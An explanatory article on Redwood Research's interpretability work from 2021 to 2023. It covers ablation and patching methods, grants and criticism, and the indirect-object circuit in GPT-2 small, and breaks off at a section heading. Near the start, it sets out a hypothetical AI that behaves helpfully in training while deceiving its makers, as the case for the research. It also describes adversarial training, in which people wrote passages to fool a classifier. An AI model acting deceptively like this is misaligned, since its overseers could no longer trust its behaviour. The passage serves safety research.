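# Redwood Research's interpretability program, 2021 to 2023, and what came of it

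## What Redwood was trying to do, and the ideas needed to follow it

Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, funded mostly by the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). From late 2021 to early 2023, one of its main lines of work was mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the constants in these operations, called weights, and engineers can read every weight and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. Redwood's program produced a detailed account of how one small language model picks a name to finish a sentence, a procedure for testing such accounts, and a group research program for newcomers. By the end, Redwood's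 leaders had come to doubt the approach.

### From a text filter to the inside of the network

Redwood began in mid-2021, before it took up interpretability, when Buck Shlegeris and several others dropped an earlier project and turned to experiments on AI safety. Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer in those years, recounts this history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around December 2021. By October 2021 the group had ten staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive, a post he held for two years, according to *Nate Thomas*, a biography on Redwood's site.

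Redwood looked for current problems that resembled the dangerous ones it expected later, and worked on them with techniques similar to those that might work later. Shlegeris called these "baby versions" in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022). Redwood did not plan to build frontier models itself. Its leaders reasoned in 2021 that an AI company will use a safety technique once the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience, and they meant to reduce the inconvenience by working out the practical problems in advance.

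The first small-scale version, begun in August 2021, was a filter for fiction. One language model continued snippets of fan fiction. A second model, the classifier, estimated whether each continuation described someone getting injured, and the system kept generating until the classifier rated a continuation as safe enough. Redwood wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find an injury it missed, and it was willing to accept many false alarms in exchange. Shlegeris told Clearer Thinking that the target was no misses with a false alarm rate of 60%. But networks pick up simple rules of thumb. Text about doing something slowly and lovingly rarely involves an injury, so the classifier could miss a sentence in which parents slowly and lovingly smother their child. Redwood tried to fix this with adversarial training. People wrote passages designed to fool the classifier, the staff added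 those passages to the training data, and the people tried again. The project was a stand-in for the problem of making a future AI system that must never take a catastrophic action, even once in a very large number of tries.

In late 2021, Redwood's leaders thought their adversarial training work was going well, a view Shlegeris now considers a little premature, and they split the lab in two. One half continued that work, while the other, led by Shlegeris, started on interpretability.

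Shlegeris and Greenblatt give several reasons for the choice. Anthropic, an AI company then less than a year old, had shared its unpublished interpretability work with Redwood, and the direction looked promising. Paul Christiano, a theorist who ran the Alignment Research Center and sat on Redwood's board, thought the idea was reasonable and had some initial project ideas. Shlegeris also thought the work suited him, because he saw himself as "pretty mathy" and better than most people in AI safety at inventing mathematical concepts and designing experiments around them. They were recalling this more than three years later, but documents from the time support the part about Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of the work Anthropic had shared, thanks Thomas, Shlegeris and Christiano in its acknowledgments. A few months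 later, Adam Scherlis, a Redwood researcher, wrote that Anthropic's work had partly inspired Redwood's.

Redwood put the safety case most plainly in the autumn of 2022, when it was recruiting for its winter research program. The case involves two AI systems that give exactly the same output on every example in the training data. One is helpful "for the right reasons", while the other is helpful because it is deceiving its makers, and will behave differently when that is to its advantage. No test built from the training data can tell them apart. A test on new situations might, if someone thinks of the right situation before the system encounters it in real use. But the two systems reach their outputs by different computations, and Redwood hoped that mature interpretability would let researchers see the difference directly. The same problem is central to what Christiano's center called eliciting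 latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt later said that if such tools were good enough, a developer could check whether an AI was plotting and decline to deploy it if so. But Redwood conceded in its recruiting text that researchers had explained almost no interesting behavior of any machine learning model, including models that were tiny for the time.

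### The parts of a transformer

The networks Redwood studied are transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and predicts the next token.

The first step, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector starts a running sum at the token's position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The rest of the network is a stack of layers, each of which reads from the residual stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the final sum into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

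Interpretability researchers often compare only two candidate tokens, the right answer and a chosen wrong one. They use the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to this difference, so the tokens are equally likely when the difference is 0, and the right answer is about 7.4 times as likely when it is 2. The usual measure of performance on text in general is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that comes next.

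A layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position by itself. For an attention head the computation at position *i* is

output*ᵢ* = *W*ₒ · Σ*ⱼ* *A**ᵢⱼ* · (*W*ᵥ · *x**ⱼ*)

where *x**ⱼ* is the residual stream at position *j*. The matrix *W*ᵥ picks out what to take from each position, the attention weights *A**ᵢⱼ* set how much to take from where, and *W*ₒ determines how the result goes into the stream at position *i*. The attention weights come from a separate calculation that compares the contents of the two positions. This separation between where a head reads and what it copies was one of the main points of the Anthropic paper, because it lets a researcher study the two halves independently. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and simply add up. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting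 from zero, so that 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behavior. Elhage and colleagues looked for circuits in toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, for example by learning that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also use a single earlier token, but it makes small, odd mistakes that researchers can read directly from the weights. A head that makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because it handles the two words of each phrase separately.

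With two layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote. This makes possible the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in the first layer copies into each position the identity of the previous token, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends strongly to any position that records a preceding "cat". It therefore attends to "sat" and copies it, raising the logit for "sat" as the next token. The mechanism doesn't depend on the particular words, and the same heads continue repeated strings of random tokens.

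Scherlis repeated this work at Redwood, and Anthropic published his report alongside the one by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood built on the idea behind his test of the explanation for the next year. He deleted a head and measured how much the loss rose. Then he replaced the head with an idealized version that did only what the explanation predicted, and calculated how much of the increase this avoided. For example, if the loss were 3.0 normally and 3.4 without the head, a substitute that gave 3.004 would avoid 99% of the increase.

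That was the percentage Scherlis found for the first-layer head, with attention fixed on exactly the previous token. For the induction head, a simple rule, attending to exact matches of the pattern and otherwise to the first token, recovered only about 65% of the effect. Allowing for matches two tokens long raised this to about 75%. So about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even for the best-understood mechanism in a two-layer toy model.

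The larger gap was in the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. It gave Redwood good terms for describing attention heads but few for the rest of the model.

### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation means deleting a component of a network to see what depends on it. Olsson and colleagues, who ran more than 50,000 ablations on attention heads, compare it to a genetic knockout experiment, in which a biologist disables a gene and observes the organism. But in a network, researchers must choose what to put in place of the component's output, because later layers still need a number there. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its real output on a different, randomly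 chosen input.

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how much this can matter. It has one attention head, which writes a single number *h* into the residual stream, 4 if the prompt is a question and 8 if it is a statement. Half of all prompts are questions. Two neurons take *h* as input. One outputs *h* − 6 and the other outputs 6 − *h*, except that each outputs zero whenever its result would be negative. The logit difference is the sum of the two outputs, which equals the distance between *h* and 6. It is therefore 2 for both questions (6 − 4) and statements (8 − 6).

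| Intervention on the head | Value of *h* | Logit difference | Probability of right over wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 8 | 2 | 88% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| Mean ablation | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Resampling ablation | 4 or 8 | 2 | 88% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet zero ablation makes the head look harmful to the network, mean ablation makes it look indispensable, and resampling ablation makes it look irrelevant.

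The problem with 0 and 6 is that the head never produces them. The downstream neurons were trained on inputs of 4 and 8, so their response to anything else is an accident of how the formula extends. Resampling avoids this by using only values that really occur, but it measures only whether it matters *which prompt* the head was reading. In this network it doesn't. The network still relies on the head to supply a number well away from 6, which resampling cannot detect because every replacement is also well away from 6.

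How much the methods differ depends on what the model computes after the component. If the logit difference were a fixed multiple of *h*, mean ablation would give the same result as the average over many resamplings. The methods disagree because the neurons' response is nonlinear, and real transformers have nonlinearities throughout.

Resampling can also create situations that never arise in a normal run, by combining activations that do. Suppose the network has a second head that always writes the same number as the first, and the logit difference is 2 minus the gap between them. In a normal run, the gap is zero and the logit difference is 2. If we resample only the first head, half the time the new number matches the second head's and nothing changes. The other half of the time, the gap is 4 and the logit difference drops to −2. The average is 0, so the network appears to have lost the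 ability entirely, even though each head is writing a number it often writes. When Redwood designed causal scrubbing, its procedure for testing explanations, a central question was which activations to swap together and which to swap separately.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

An activation is any number or vector that a network computes on the way to its answer. Resampling replaces an activation with the one from a randomly chosen input. In activation patching, a researcher instead chooses the other input so that the two inputs differ in one respect.

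*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", while the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and position with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If it stays at "Rome", the information is probably elsewhere, though this could also happen if the model holds the information in two places and only one was changed. In practice, researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position, over many pairs of prompts, to map where the relevant information is as it moves through the network.

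The choice of prompt pair determines which components can appear on the map. Both prompts here call for the name of a city, so any component that makes the answer a city, rather than a date or a color, has much the same output in both runs. Patching it changes little, so it stays off the map however important it is. With the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was built in", a different set of components would appear.

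Activation patching has several names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also counts zero and mean ablation as types of patching. The review describes path patching, which Redwood researchers helped develop, as extending the technique from whole components to the connections between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still ranks activation patching as the main technique for causal experiments on a network's internals.

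### Dates

- **August 2021.** Redwood begins the injury classifier.
- **Late 2021.** The laboratory splits its research between adversarial training and interpretability.
- **22 December 2021.** Anthropic publishes *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Redwood had seen in draft.
- **Winter of 2021–22.** Redwood runs its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a general course in machine learning skills.
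- **8 March 2022.** Anthropic publishes its longer study of induction heads, with Scherlis's replication.
- **Late 2022.** Redwood releases its study of the circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, and its work on causal scrubbing.
- **13 November 2022.** Applications close for the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a group research program planned mainly for January.
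- **December 2022.** During a week's break in REMIX, Shlegeris goes back over the case for mechanistic interpretability and finds it much weaker than a year before.
- **First half of 2023.** Redwood turns to problems where access to a model's internals might beat methods that use only its inputs and outputs.

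## The grants, and what outsiders said about the return on them

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money for Redwood's interpretability work but never set a specific amount for it. In 2021, when Redwood was a few months old, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totaling $9.42 million. In August 2022, it recommended another $10.7 million to last 18 months. A further $5.3 million, with no stated period, came in June 2023. That date is from Longterm Wiki's *Grant zlYR-k8r4n*, a copy of the foundation's grant record.

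All of this was general support, so Redwood's managers decided how to divide it. The foundation described the laboratory's purpose as research on aligning advanced AI and didn't mention interpretability. The money also paid for the injury classifier, the adversarial training that followed, the training programs, and Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran for itself and other organizations. No published figure gives interpretability's share, but tax filings and other funders' announcements put a limit on it.

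### Where the money came from

The filings collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* give Redwood's total contributions for each year. Two grants from outside Open Philanthropy are on record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which advises wealthy donors, lists $1.274 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists another $1.098 million. A separate $3 million grant in June 2023 was for the shared office, which was still a Redwood project at the time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation*.

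| Year | Contributions | From Open Philanthropy | Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Source unknown | Redwood's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90m | $9.42m | none found | $4.48m | $2.34m |
| 2022 | $11.97m | $10.70m | $1.27m | 0 | $12.76m |
| 2023 | $9.40m | $8.30m | $1.10m | 0 | $12.59m |
| Total | $35.27m | $28.42m | $2.37m | $4.48m | $27.69m |

For 2022 and 2023, the known grants match the filings to the dollar. In 2022, for example, grants of $10,700,000 and $1,274,000 add up to the $11,974,000 in the filing. The filed totals therefore don't include the $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had promised Redwood and reportedly never paid.

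The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists no grant to Redwood, so $4.48 million of Redwood's 2021 contributions has no known source. Open Philanthropy therefore gave between 81% and 93% of Redwood's $35.27 million in contributions over the three years. The lower figure counts only the $28.42 million it is known to have given, and the higher one assumes it also gave the $4.48 million.

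### What Redwood spent

Redwood saved a lot of its contributions, so they are a poor measure of what the research cost. By the end of 2022 it had taken in $25.95 million, including small amounts of other income, and spent $15.10 million ($2.34 million + $12.76 million). It held the remaining $10.85 million as net assets.

Intellispect, a site that reproduces nonprofit filings line by line, gives more detail for 2022. Redwood had 38 employees that year. Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes came to $5.50 million, office space to $2.07 million, and information technology to $1.39 million. The filing groups Constellation, research on "AI interpretability and adversarial training techniques", and preparation for MLAB in a single entry, so it doesn't separate the two research programs.

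Nate Thomas, replying to critics on behalf of Redwood Research in 2023, said that about a third of Open Philanthropy's first $20 million was for running Constellation, Redwood's office. If Constellation also accounted for a third of the $15.10 million Redwood spent through the end of 2022, everything else cost about $10.1 million. That is a rough ceiling on interpretability spending, since it also includes adversarial training, the first bootcamps and management. Half of it would be about $5 million, but the only basis for choosing half is that Redwood divided its researchers between interpretability and adversarial training in late 2021.

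Redwood's 2023 expenses of $12,590,834 need correcting because they include money and other assets it gave away. Constellation became a separate organization that year, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records that Redwood transferred $4.34 million and some other assets to it. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* puts all of Redwood's giving in 2023 at $5,095,655. Subtracting that leaves about $7.5 million, which still includes the cost of running the office before the separation. By then, Redwood was also moving away from interpretability.

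### The critics' case on output and cost

At the end of March 2023, an anonymous group posted a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement from which Redwood recruited most of its staff. The group had shown Redwood a draft first. They mainly argued that Redwood had produced some useful research but too little for the money and staff time it used.

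They thought the paper on how GPT-2 small picks a name was Redwood's best published work, but no more impressive than a study of how a small network learns arithmetic, done mainly by two independent researchers, or a method for finding what a language model represents as true, done by two PhD students. By their count, Redwood had received just over $21 million in about two years, 3.5 times as much per year as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley with about $3 million a year.

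The filings show that Redwood had received almost $26 million by the end of 2022, more than the critics knew. But the ratio of 3.5 implies $10.5 million a year, which includes the Constellation office. The critics' own estimate for Redwood without the office was $14 million over two years, or $7 million a year, which lowers the ratio to 2.3. In a later comment, they estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years. Redwood had actually spent roughly $10.1 million outside the office by the end of 2022, so this accusation is much milder than the headline figure of $21 million suggests.

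Several people objected to the comparison itself. Nuño Sempere, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that the grants paid for more than one paper, so a cheap paper as good as Redwood's best one doesn't show that Redwood should have cost as little. Neel Nanda, who had done most of the arithmetic study, called the argument poor and somewhat unfair, and rated causal scrubbing about as highly as the name paper. A member of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, replied that Redwood's training programs and wider recruiting had been the group's largest source of hires, with three employees and two people on trial.

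Thomas said that Redwood considered causal scrubbing its most significant work, substantially more important than the name paper. The critics agreed that it was novel and addressed an important problem, but doubted that it would be practical. They also complained that Redwood had published it only as forum posts, where most machine learning researchers would never see it. Conferences had accepted two Redwood papers by then, one on adversarial training and one on the name circuit.

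But Thomas agreed that Redwood's rate of output was too low. He called trying to grow too quickly Redwood's most important error so far, and said he felt bad that this had contributed to some staff having an unexpectedly bad experience. The critics also alleged harsh working conditions. They attributed 25–30% of Redwood's spending to expanding projects such as REMIX before it had a research agenda it was confident in, but they gave no calculation, and the filings can't confirm the figure. The filings do show that Redwood shrank fast. Salaries fell from $5.06 million in 2022 to $3.32 million in 2023 and $0.74 million in 2024, although the separation from Constellation probably accounts for some of the drop.

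The grant amounts are now fairly clear, and Redwood's chief executive accepted that the pace was too slow. Whether the research was worth the cost depends on the value of causal scrubbing and the name circuit, and in 2023 the two sides mostly exchanged impressions of that value.

### Whether Redwood lacked experienced researchers

The critics blamed much of the trouble on a shortage of senior machine learning staff. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate. Shlegeris had a background in software engineering and limited experience of machine learning research, and Thomas's doctorate was in physics. An employee with a PhD in machine learning had recently left. The critics thought more experienced staff would have foreseen that the adversarial training project would fail,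 since hundreds of researchers had worked on similar defenses for almost a decade without success. They also thought such staff might have spared Redwood at least two disruptive changes of direction.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, disagreed with the critics about Shlegeris. He judged Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning PhDs, weaker at experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of the critics changed their minds as a result. Nanda said he would respect the skills of someone with four years at a leading AI company notably more than those of a new PhD graduate. He also thought that ordinary machine learning experience helps little in interpretability and can teach bad habits. He wanted Redwood to hire more experienced people, but mainly for adversarial training.

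Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it began the adversarial training project, and that its mistakes there were not due to ignorance of the field. Steinhardt's account of the follow-up work only partly supports him. Steinhardt defended the choice of problem and warned that the critics' method would make any ambitious program look bad in its early years. But he said that Redwood had taken several months to make a decision that should have taken one or two, partly because it was unfamiliar with earlier research. At one point the team spent a few weeks stuck on what was essentially a known problem.

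Nobody disputed the basic facts about credentials. The evidence that inexperience slowed Redwood down is fairly credible because it comes from an adviser who was otherwise defending Redwood, but it concerns adversarial training. The critics offered less evidence about interpretability. They said they had heard that many REMIX projects failed because they had too little mentorship, but they gave no examples.

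### Redwood's ties to its main funder

Holden Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was Redwood's treasurer in its 2021 and 2022 filings. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, appears as a director in the 2023 filing. Karnofsky left the board in November 2023 and Cotra in August 2024. Redwood paid neither of them. Open Philanthropy staff worked from Constellation, as the foundation disclosed, and the critics reported that the foundation paid Redwood for the space.

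The personal ties are harder to check. According to the critique, two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a Redwood board member was married to a different one. The critics named no one. A commenter asked who these people were, whether the relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced those grants. Tax filings and grant pages don't contain the answers. Thomas's reply didn't address the subject, as another commenter pointed out.

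The critics worried that these ties would keep Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially and give Redwood little reason to publish, because its main funder could already see its unpublished work. One reply was that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible, since people had criticized FTX's investors after its collapse for not having them. Thomas gave some evidence for this view, writing that Karnofsky and Cotra had warned him several times about growing too fast. At least on that question, people from the funder were more skeptical than Redwood's management. Thomas took the risk anyway, and he didn't say whether the warnings came before or after the $10.7 million grant. Public information identifies Nick Beckstead, not Karnofsky, as the official responsible for the 2021 grants, but the foundation's short grant descriptions don't explain why it chose the amounts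 it did.

### Whether the money would have done more elsewhere

Redwood was unusually well funded for a nonprofit laboratory. Its 2022 grant works out to $7.1 million a year. The closest grant the critics found to another nonprofit AI safety laboratory funded by Open Philanthropy was $5.16 million in late 2022, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*. They understood that this grant was to last more than a year. They had originally claimed that no other nonprofit laboratory had received nearly as much from the foundation, but added an exception for OpenAI after a reader reminded them that it was a nonprofit when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017.

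Nanda argued that the comparison with other laboratories was irrelevant, because Open Philanthropy had more money than it could find uses for and wouldn't have given much more to others if Redwood hadn't existed. Steinhardt answered that grantmakers' time was scarce even if money wasn't, and that Redwood had used a good deal of it. He thought the foundation had passed over some academics who were obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then acknowledged having a list of such academics from Steinhardt and contacting them too slowly. This supports Steinhardt's complaint about the foundation, though the grantmaker attributed the delay mainly to a backlog of emergency applications after the FTX collapse, not to Redwood.

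Open Philanthropy continued to fund Redwood after the critique, making both June 2023 grants about two months later. In 2024 Redwood received only $9,659 in contributions and drew on its savings. It spent $2.92 million that year, including a final $250,000 transfer to Constellation listed in Siviq, another database of filings. Open Philanthropy's funding still continued after the interpretability program ended. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a 2025 grant of $1.1 million for Redwood to work with outside researchers on technical AI safety.

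## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the Redwood paper that the critics rated highest, explains one small behavior of a real language model. It traces how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Kevin Wang came up with the project, and Shlegeris's contribution was to urge the team to find the biggest circuit ever. The other authors were Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and Jacob Steinhardt.

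GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. It was tiny next to even the commercial models of 2022, but much larger than the two-layer toy models in which Anthropic had found induction heads. The team chose the task largely because a short algorithm solves it, which made a simple mechanism more likely. They warned that the task was probably a poor guide to how hard other behaviors would be to explain.

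### The task and the comparison sentences

In the paper, the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Each sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again as the person who gives or says something to the other. The repeated name is the subject ("John" in the example). The name that appears only once is the indirect object ("Mary"), and the model should predict it as the next word.

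The team generated its sentences from 15 templates. In one, two people are working at some place, and then one gives the other an object. The places and objects came from short lists of common words. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, each a single token, which kept the positions lined up from sentence to sentence. Each template also had a version with the two opening names swapped, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first name or always choosing the second.

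GPT-2 small is very good at this. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference between them was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference ignores those words, so it measures the model's choice between Mary and John but doesn't explain why the model predicts a name there at all.

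For comparison, the team also filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". A name still fits at the end, but no name appears twice, so there is no single right answer. The team used these sentences to get replacement activations for patching and to compute the averages for mean ablation, its standard way of removing a head.

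The choice of averages strongly affected the results. In an early version of the work, the team averaged over the two-name sentences. Those averages still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, because every sentence in the set repeats a name. Removing the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to have little effect on the model. Averages from the three-name sentences removed that information too. The team computed them separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

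### Patching one connection at a time

Ordinary activation patching, applied to a head, mixes two effects. The head adds something to the residual stream that goes straight to the output, and later heads also read what it wrote and change their own behavior. The team introduced path patching to measure the direct effect alone. For head 9.9 and its direct effect on the output, the procedure takes four runs of the model:

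1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the three-name version of the sentence and store those outputs too.
3. Run the Mary and John sentence again, holding every head at its stored output from run 1, except 9.9, which gets its output from run 2. The MLPs compute as usual. Record the final state of the residual stream.
4. Run the Mary and John sentence once more, put the recorded state in place of the normal one, and read off the logits.

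Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from head 9.9 that passes through another head. This leaves only the effect of 9.9's own contribution, including anything the MLPs do to it on the way. If the logit difference drops, that contribution carried information about which name was right.

The receiving end can also be one input of a later head instead of the output. Run 4 then shows how the change affects that head and everything after it. This let the team work backward from the output to the heads that feed it, then to the heads that feed those. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Redwood later worked out a more general theory of the method.

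### The heads that write the answer

When the team patched the direct connection from each head to the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. At the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, these three heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. The team hypothesized that they copy whatever name they attend to, so it called them name mover heads.

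Two checks supported this. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. For the second check, the team took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP, and passed it through only the part of the head that determines what it copies, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

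Patching 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These two heads also attend to the right name, but their output lowers its score. They scored 98% on the copying test with the sign reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. The team named them negative name movers and guessed, without direct evidence, that they make the model's predictions less confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

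### How the name movers avoid John

Both names appear in the sentence, so something must steer the name movers toward Mary. A head sets its attention by comparing a query, computed at its current position, with a key computed at each position it could attend to. The key at "Mary" can't contain much about the answer, because Mary comes early in the sentence and GPT-2's heads can't attend to later words. The team therefore looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries at the final "to".

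Using path patching, the team identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads therefore normally suppress the name movers' attention to the subject, so the team called them S-inhibition heads. On average, they put 51% of their attention on the second "John".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name itself, in effect "avoid John", or a location, "avoid the place where John first appeared". To separate the two, the team built six sets of sentences, one for each combination of a right, wrong or random name with a right or wrong location. It then copied the heads' outputs on those sentences into the model's runs on the original ones.

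| Name the heads pass on | Logit difference with the right location | Logit difference with the wrong location |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Indirect object ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up. If *P* is 1 for the right location and −1 for the wrong one, and *N* is 1, 0 or −1 for the right, random or wrong name, then

logit difference ≈ 2.31*P* + 0.99*N*

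with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Location therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. When both signals are wrong, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it normally prefers Mary.

One of the paper's more surprising results is that the heads pass information partly by pointer. They pass along where a piece of information is, and that location determines what a later head reads. The location seems to be relative, something like "so many tokens before the second John". When the team copied in outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts both mentions of John by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

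### Where the location comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the location of the first. Earlier heads must therefore have written that location at the second "John", and the team found four heads that do this.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the paper calls duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend instead to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. To find the earlier heads that supply them with information about which token came before "went", the team patched connections into their keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, the previous token heads.

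All six heads do the same jobs on meaningless text. The team fed the model strings of 100 random tokens, each string repeated once, and scored where each head attended. The previous token heads had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. The duplicate token heads were among the top three for attending to the earlier copy of the same token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that earlier copy.

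The team then patched into the S-inhibition heads' keys and added three heads with less distinct attention patterns to the circuit. Head 0.10 roughly resembles a duplicate token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 roughly resemble induction heads. The team thinks these heads amplify the location signal.

In Anthropic's account, an induction head at the second "John" would make "went" more likely as the next word, but in this circuit, later heads use its output as a sign of where "John" appeared before. The team tested this by changing the location information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. The resulting drop was at least 88% as large as the drop from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its location produced less than 8% of the drop. This is good evidence that the location signal starts with the duplicate token and induction heads,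 though the team didn't work out how they encode it.

### The heads that step in

Almost every job in the circuit is done by several heads, so the team worried that it had missed some. When it removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads normally contribute the most to the answer.

The team removed the name movers and repeated its path patching. Heads that normally contribute little became the main contributors, and head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, now pushed slightly in favor of the right name. From the heads that helped after the removal, the team kept eight that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group, and named them backup name movers. It called the cutoff arbitrary and said the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behavior.

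The eight heads behave differently from one another. In ordinary runs, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 look much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 favors the subject. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but the paper's main text describes it as copying the subject and the appendix as writing negatively.

The team hypothesized that the spare components resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step. Spares would help a model trained this way keep working when other parts are off. Later researchers have examined this hypothesis more closely.

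The discovery also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because a researcher who began by removing the name movers could reasonably have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Mary and John, from start to finish

In the paper's summary, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains.

1. **At "went".** The previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, record that the token before was "John".
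2. **At the second "John".** The duplicate token heads, 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0, find the first "John" and write down where it was. The induction heads, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9, reach the same result by another route. They match the current "John" with the record left at "went".
3. **At the final "to".** The S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend to the second "John" and bring over the location of the first one, along with the name.
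4. **Still at the final "to".** This information enters the queries of the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They turn away from both mentions of John, attend to "Mary", and raise its logit.
5. **In the same place.** The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, take back part of the increase. The eight backup heads matter mainly if the name movers are missing.

If the sentence had opened with "When John and Mary", the heads would have the same functions, but the pointer from the second "John" would point further back.

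The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Most act at a single token position, and together they account for 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position. ICLR 2023 accepted *Interpretability in the Wild*, and the abstract on the conference website gives 28 heads in seven classes, but the heads listed individually in the November 2022 text add up to 26.

### Three tests of a circuit

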